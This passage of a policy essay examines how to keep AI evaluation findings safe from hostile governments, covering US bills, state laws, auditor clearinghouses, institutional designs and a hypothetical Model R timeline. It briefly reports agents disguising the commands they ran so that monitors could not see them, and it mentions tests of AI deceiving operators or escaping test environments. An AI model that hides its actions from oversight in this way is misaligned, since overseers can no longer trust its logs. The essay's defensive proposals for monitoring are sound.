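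| If this is missing | What the stranger can't do |
|---|---|
| The model version | Run the test again on the same model |
| The prompts and settings | Know whether a new result differs because the instructions did |
| The scoring code | Tell a change in the model from a change in the grading |
| The logs | Check what happened in the original runs |

Even with everything in place, a rerun will rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs because of the model's version, its settings or chance. Suppose Model K, working alone, broke into the mock network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, another ten attempts have about a 15% chance of producing one success or none. A minister could order a rerun, get a low number by luck and announce that the danger had been exaggerated. With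 100 attempts, the chance of seeing a success rate of 10% or less would be far below one in 10,000. Institutes that want their findings to withstand a hostile rerun should therefore repeat their tests many times and publish the number of attempts.

The logs also need protection from the model under test. Wijk and colleagues estimated that in more than 7% of their transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it ran. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. An institute can reduce this risk by recording activity from outside the agent's environment and immediately copying the record to a system the agent cannot reach.

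Results from closed models are harder to recheck because the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and outsiders can use the model only through the company's servers. Once the company retires that version or ends an evaluator's access, the evaluator can't rerun the tests, however carefully the institute kept everything else. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps a later rerun possible but doesn't give outsiders a right to one.

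Before testing a model, an evaluator could ask for a contract that requires the developer to keep the tested version for several years and let a named outsider run it. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights so that the outsider could confirm it had received the same model. Companies might reasonably object to the cost and the risk of theft. Having the outsider work on the developer's premises, as METR did, would reduce the risk of theft.

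### State laws and federal preemption

American states can require companies to disclose information whether or not the federal government supports this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028 and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

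These laws create records that a president cannot delete. If Model K's developer reported a serious incident to California, the state would still have the report whatever a federal minister said about the model. But none of the three laws requires a state to repeat a federal institute's tests, and an audit mostly shows whether a company followed its own safety plan, which could be weak.

Congress could override these laws through federal preemption, which means that a national law displaces state law on the same subject. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Members of Congress have since made several attempts at a national law:

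- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the details).
- In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reports that they narrowed its preemption after seven weeks of consultation. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists it as pending in committee.
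- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these had become law by early December, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard could follow. The state laws therefore still face a threat, though not an immediate one.

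A federal law could be at least as strong as state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report critical incidents, even in states with no such law. One set of rules would also be cheaper to follow than several.

The bill matters for the survival of findings because it would change who receives the reports. Developers would report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, in the same department as the American testing centre. A president could dismiss that official at will. If the law also ended reporting to the states, one hostile leadership would control records that several governments now receive separately. Congress could avoid this by setting one national standard and requiring developers to send the same reports to any state that asks for them.

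### A clearinghouse for auditors

Whichever government requires an audit, a developer that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what counts as independence, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different levels of scrutiny. Desai runs an auditing firm and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

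The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to stand between AI developers and their auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and decide which firm audited which developer. The proposal responds partly to *Slaughter*, the 2026 Supreme Court ruling on dismissals. Because the ruling will make it harder for neutral federal agencies to do the testing themselves, private auditors would do it under federal oversight.

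Neutral assignment is the best part of the plan. Developers would no longer award the contracts, so an auditor who reported a serious danger would not lose the next one for it. Several accredited firms would also be harder to silence than one institute, since a minister cannot dismiss a private company's staff.

But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, exposed to the pressures it was designed to avoid. A hostile head could accredit friendly firms, drop critical ones or send difficult models to the least capable auditor. A similar body, the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, has had its leadership changed under presidents of both parties. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, removed its chair in 2021, and the next permanent chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the commission's chair. The audits continued, which supports spreading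 the work among private firms, but new leaders could still change how strictly the board policed those firms.

Opt-in fees are another weakness, because a developer that expected bad results could stay out. The scheme would work better if a law required audits and the clearinghouse assigned audit firms by lottery from a public list. The clearinghouse should also have to give written reasons for removing a firm from the list, which the firm could challenge in court.

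Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run a pooled fund and set the qualifications for assessors. A president couldn't dismiss the fund's managers, but the plan would depend on companies continuing to contribute and opening their models to the assessors.

### Goodwill and official weight

Critics of outside evaluation object to more than how auditors are chosen. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators are not really independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. Once evaluations become routine, a developer may only have to say that nobody found a danger, even if the evaluators had just two days and half the data. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that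 a poorly designed system could protect companies more than people.

Publishing the limits of an investigation, as METR did, makes it harder to present a narrow result as a general finding of safety. But evaluators also need a legal right of access, and Europe has moved towards one. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. The code is a guide to complying with the act, not a law, but a developer that ignores it has to show regulators that it complies in some other way.

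Ministers also don't have to follow outside findings. Unlike Eurostat, which had legal powers to back its findings on Greece's deficit, American medical societies had no such powers, but their vaccine advice still had influence because insurers chose to keep paying for the recommended vaccines. An AI evaluator could gain influence in the same way if insurers, hospitals or foreign governments refused to buy a model without the evaluator's report.

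Outside bodies can also use the American rulemaking process. When a federal agency proposes a binding rule, it generally has to take public comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if it does not. Suppose METR had repeated the Model K trial and a department then proposed to repeal its rule keeping the model off sensitive networks. If the department took comments on the repeal, METR could submit its results and officials would have to explain why they disagreed, whereas they could ignore the same results if METR only posted them on its website.

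## How could an AI safety institute be built to withstand a hostile leadership?

Congress has never formally authorised the American testing centre, according to FedScoop. The bill that has come closest to doing so would make the centre harder to abolish, but would do little to stop a commerce secretary from dismissing its director or withholding its reports. Other designs protect findings better, but each has a different weakness. The safest arrangement therefore divides the work among several bodies, though it still depends on Congress continuing to fund it.

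### The House bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. The main text is in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

Under the bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who must have suitable experience. The bill does not mention a fixed term, a Senate vote or grounds for dismissal. American courts generally assume that whoever appoints an official can remove them, so the director would still serve at will.

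The director "may" release an evaluation if he or she thinks it appropriate, but would not have to. Because the choice is the director's, a director could have argued that the White House's June instruction to stop publishing was not binding. The secretary could then have dismissed that director and appointed a more obliging one.

The centre could publish information from a developer only with the developer's consent. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets when developers take part voluntarily, but the bill doesn't say whether a test result counts as the developer's information. A company that disliked a result could argue that it does and block the report, even if the minister weren't hostile. The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using what a developer shares to regulate its related activities, which could limit a finding's use even if it were published.

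Each year the secretary would send two congressional committees a report on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. Congress should therefore learn of a dangerous capability eventually, but in the secretary's words and perhaps many months late. The director could send assessments directly to the White House's security and science offices, but the bill does not provide for sending them directly to Congress.

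The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the $10 million that Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the amount "insufficient". He proposed $100 million and an end to the bill's limit of 15 specially paid experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The section would expire five years after becoming law, so a later leadership could end the centre by not renewing it.

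The bill addresses only one of the six pressures, cuts to money or access, and only partly, since access would still be voluntary. It adds almost no protection against dismissals, loyal appointees, blocked reports, deletions or contrary findings. The centre's publications would go through NIST's internal review where the director considered it practicable, which might make a slanted report harder to issue. The bill's main benefit is that a secretary could no longer close the centre without asking Congress.

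AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the committee's vote. In a statement from her office, Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she hoped the House would take it up before this Congress ends in January. A similar bill in the last Congress was endorsed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but went no further than the committee, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

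### Rival bills

In February 2026, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced a rival bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would allow more secrecy than Obernolte's. If a company marked what it shared as confidential, only the company and the centre could see it. Read literally, that would shut out Congress's auditors and any second tester. The centre could publish combined, anonymous information, but the bill's section on the centre does not require it to publish any evaluation.

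The discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June would better protect the centre's money and records. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) authorises $100 million a year for three years and lets the centre charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors, which it can spend "without further appropriation". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports and auditors' findings. If they did, a federal leadership would not hold the only copies.

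The fee account is vulnerable because the director "may" collect fees, and so may also decide not to. In February 2025, Russell Vought, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, made a similar decision. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress, and Vought told the Fed that it needed nothing for the next quarter. A law requiring the director to collect the fees would remove that choice.

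The House Democrats' AI commission said the June draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The newest proposals go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

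These bills would give findings far more influence over what companies do. But the president could dismiss the leaders of any such regulator at will if it had the power to block models, and hostile successors could approve a model that the regulator's own scientists had found dangerous.

### Four designs compared

An office inside a department, with duties set by statute, would be the easiest to create. Companies already give the American centre unreleased models with their safeguards reduced, and its staff can work with intelligence agencies on classified tests. Congress could set publication deadlines that a court might enforce. The weakness of this design is that everyone above the scientists works for the president.

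A body of several members with no power over companies would be harder to take over quickly. If it had five scientists serving ten-year terms, with one term ending every two years, a new president could normally replace only two of them in a four-year term. Members would vote on reports and could publish their disagreements. This design depends on courts accepting that such a body has no executive power, which they have not yet decided. Empty seats could also stop it from working. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals, could not decide cases for about five years from January 2017 because it had too few members.

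An office under the legislature has the best protection from a president, who could not edit its reports or fire its head unilaterally. Congress could start one without a new statute by funding the Office of Technology Assessment again, since the law that created it is still in force. But developers would not be required to give the office their models, and the executive branch would control its staff's security clearances. A hostile majority in Congress could also cut off the office's funding, as one did in 1995.

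The fourth design is a non-profit with a charter from Congress and a legal right to test models. Its scientists would not be government employees, and it could keep its own records and publish without a minister's approval. The weak point is enforcement. If a developer refused to allow testing and the Justice Department declined to act, the non-profit might have to sue and wait for years.

A charter also gives little protection if the president appoints the board. Congress founded the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent non-profit, but the president appoints most of its directors. In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of them and took over its building. A judge ruled this unlawful in May, but an appeals court let the administration keep control during the appeal.

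The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress chartered in 1863, elects its own members and leaders. The National Academies could therefore publish their 2025 review of the evidence on greenhouse gases while the administration was trying to repeal EPA's finding that these gases endanger public health. They funded the review themselves. An AI non-profit would need a board chosen in a similar way and an endowment large enough to buy computing power.

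| Pressure | Office in a department | Multi-member body | Office under the legislature | Chartered non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing authors | Weak for the director, better for career staff | Good, if courts uphold the protection | Good against a president | Good, if the board chooses its own members |
| Replacing them with loyal appointees | Weak | Slow, but empty seats can stop the work | Good, unless the president and legislature agree | Good, on the same condition |
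| Blocking publication | Depends on legal deadlines | Needs a majority of members | Good against a president | Good, except for classified or company material |
| Deleting published work | Weak without outside copies | Fairly good | Good | Good |
| Cutting money or access | Weak | Weak | Weak on access and exposed to the legislature on money | Weak on access, better on money if endowed |
| Issuing a contrary finding | Easy, and it carries the institute's name | Easy for a minister, but not in the body's name | The same | Easy, and officials can ignore the non-profit |

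None of the designs is strong on both money and access. For most of the other pressures, one design is strong where another is weak. A layered arrangement would combine three of them. Testing would stay in the department, which has the best access. An office under the legislature would keep copies and publish results. A non-profit would run a second set of tests to check the department's work.

The second tester could also do some tests better. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan for continuous testing by government and outside groups. A committee aide suggested that weapons-related tests may need national security expertise, while outsiders may have the skills to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

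### An evaluation finished three weeks before a handover

Suppose the American centre finishes testing Model R, a hypothetical frontier model, on December 30. A new president takes office on January 20, and the developer plans to release the model on February 10. Working alone, Model R took control of the pumps at a mock water company in 34 of 100 attempts, compared with 2 for the best earlier model. The incoming commerce secretary has called such tests scaremongering.

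The table compares what could plausibly happen under the present arrangement and under the layered one. The present arrangement, as of November 2026, includes an acting director and an informal reporting line to the White House.

| Date | Present American arrangement | Layered design |
|---|---|---|
| December 30 | The testers send a draft to the acting director. No law sets a deadline. | The scientists sign the result. The custodian receives the report and test code, and already has the logs. A 14-day clock starts. |
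| January 2 | The developer asks for time to check the draft for trade secrets. | The developer and security agencies get a week to propose cuts to the method, but not to the result. One scientist attaches a signed dissent, because nobody was guarding the mock network and 34% may be too high for a real one. |
| January 9 | A White House office asks to see the draft. Outgoing officials leave the decision to their successors. | The second tester finishes its own 100 attempts on the same version of the model. It records 27 successes. |
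| January 13 | Nothing happens. | The custodian publishes the result, the dissent and the second tester's figure. Water companies start checking their systems. |
| January 20 | New leaders arrive and put all unpublished reports under review. | New leaders arrive. They can dismiss the director but cannot withdraw the report. |
| January 29 | The secretary appoints an ally as director and dismisses two testers who are still on probation. | The secretary cites the dissent, calls the result exaggerated and orders a new test with people guarding the network. |
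| February 10 | The developer releases the model. The secretary says the centre found nothing to worry about. | The developer releases the model with the president's support. |
| March 2 | A newspaper reports a leak that nobody can confirm. The developer has retired the version the centre tested. | The institute reports 12 successes in 100 attempts against a guarded network. The custodian keeps the first result online beside the new one. |

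The gap between 34 and 27 successes could easily be chance, so the second tester's figure supports the first result. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall to 12. The secretary was therefore partly right, since guards make a real difference, and the layered design let the secretary show this. It also let elected leaders decide whether to release the model. But water companies got four weeks' warning, and the secretary had to order a test instead of just denying the danger.

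The present arrangement could turn out better than the table suggests. No law forbids the acting director from publishing the report on December 31, but doing so would mean taking a risk in the last days of an administration. California's SB 53 would also require the developer to publish a summary of its own risk assessment when it released the model, but the summary would reveal the danger only if the developer had found it too.

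The layered design also has to work when publication falls during a change of leadership. An outgoing secretary might use a permitted 14-day delay, which would move publication to January 27, a week after the new leaders arrive. Those leaders must not be able to delay it again. The custodian should be a permanent office rather than a congressional committee, because committees get new members when a new Congress meets on January 3.

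A president might also claim constitutional authority to keep security information from Congress, and courts rarely settle such disputes quickly. The custodian should therefore receive the logs as the test runs, so that it already has them by the time anyone objects.

The layered design works worst if the hostile leaders arrive before the test begins. They could decide not to test Model R, and there would be no result to publish. Only the second tester could then produce one, and only if it could start a test without the department's permission.

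### Sample clauses

A law for the layered design could include clauses like these, here in plain words:

1. Before an evaluation begins, the institute must tell the custodian which version of the model it will test, how many attempts it plans and when it expects to finish.
2. The scientists who run the evaluation write and sign the result. The director may add comments but may not change it.
3. The institute must copy the logs to the custodian as the test runs, and the report and test code on the day the scientists sign.
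4. Fourteen days after the signing, the custodian publishes the result, its uncertainty, the model version and an outline of the method. The secretary may delay this once, for up to 14 days, by publishing a signed explanation of the harm it would cause.
5. If nobody has signed a result within 30 days of the planned finishing date, the custodian publishes the scores it holds and labels them unsigned.
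6. Any scientist who worked on the evaluation may attach a signed dissent. Nobody may remove it or punish its author.
7. The developer must keep the tested version for three years and give the second tester the same access as the institute. The second tester may begin a test on its own initiative.
8. A department that rejects a published result must, within 30 days, identify an error in it or publish the evidence for a different one.
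9. The institute may change its standard test settings at any time, but must report results under both the old and the new settings for the next two models it tests.

The fifth clause prevents an endless review, because the time limit starts on a date that the institute set before it knew the result. Unsigned scores could mislead people, but the label warns readers, and the scientists can avoid the problem by signing on time.

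The eighth clause applies to departments because American courts do not treat the president as an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. A president could still call a finding false without giving reasons. The clause would also be hard to enforce unless the law specified who could sue, such as states or water companies that had relied on the result.

The seventh clause needs a legal duty behind it, because developers could refuse to sign if Congress only wrote the same terms into today's voluntary agreements. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and asked for independent evaluations that developers could not refuse.

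### What the protections would cost

Rules that make results hard to suppress also make mistakes slower to correct. Suppose a fault in the scoring code had counted ten of Model R's failures as successes. The custodian might have published the score of 34 before anyone noticed, and a water company might have shut down equipment unnecessarily. The second tester would catch some of these errors, but not one in code that both testers used. The institute should therefore be able to add a correction the same day, with the original still visible beneath it.

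Fixed deadlines could also make scientists timid. A team that must publish in two weeks may choose easy questions or write conclusions too vague to be proved wrong. Registering the test plan in advance helps with the vagueness, because readers can compare the report with the plan.

Developers may share less with an institute that must publish every result after two weeks. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, ABC News reports, but it might be less enthusiastic if that centre had to publish results for models OpenAI had not announced. If access stays voluntary, one refusal from a leading developer would leave the institute unable to assess that company's newest models. A law could let the custodian withhold an unreleased model's name until its launch, as long as the result itself came out on time.

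Compulsory access would solve that problem, but a separate body should enforce it so that the scientists keep their protection from dismissal.

Detailed laws also go out of date. The Obernolte–Trahan draft defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. This rule is clear, but a dangerous future model might need fewer. Obernolte's own bill instead lets the director, working with other agencies, define which systems it covers and update the definition. This would be easier to keep current, but a hostile director could narrow the definition until it left out the models that mattered. A compromise would be to set a minimum definition in law that the institute could broaden but not narrow.

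Even the list of dangers can change quickly. In one committee meeting in June, members added AI agents and AI that does its own AI research to Obernolte's bill. The law should therefore set out who signs, who holds the copies and when results come out, and leave the tests to the scientists.

Finally, the layered design costs more. Repeating every test could nearly double the computing bill, which the American centre would struggle to afford on its present budget. To save money, the second tester could repeat only the tests that scored above a danger level the institute had set in advance, plus a few others chosen at random to catch scores that were too low.

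### How Britain would differ

Britain's AI Security Institute could use most of the same clauses, and the American limits on protecting scientists would not apply. But a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers who disliked a finding could usually repeal the clauses protecting it. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, which would give the institute time to publish but would not stop a determined government.

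The custodian should therefore be someone a majority cannot easily replace. The best existing model is the head of the National Audit Office, who examines government spending for Parliament. This official serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses can end it early. The prime minister can propose a candidate only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who is an opposition MP. The National Audit Office could hold copies of AI evaluations without learning to run them.

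The Model R timetable would also work differently in Britain. Three weeks before a general election, Parliament has already dissolved and its committees no longer exist, so a law could not rely on a committee to receive reports, but the National Audit Office keeps working through an election. During the campaign, civil servants avoid announcements that might affect the vote, and a warning about a new AI model could easily count as one. Official statistics with dates set in advance normally still come out, so an automatic release date would be even more useful in Britain than in the United States.

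A new British prime minister can take office the day after an election, while an American president-elect waits more than two months. A governing party can also change its leader, or a prime minister can replace the technology secretary, without any election. A British institute may therefore get no warning that its leadership is about to change, so it should deposit its records continuously.
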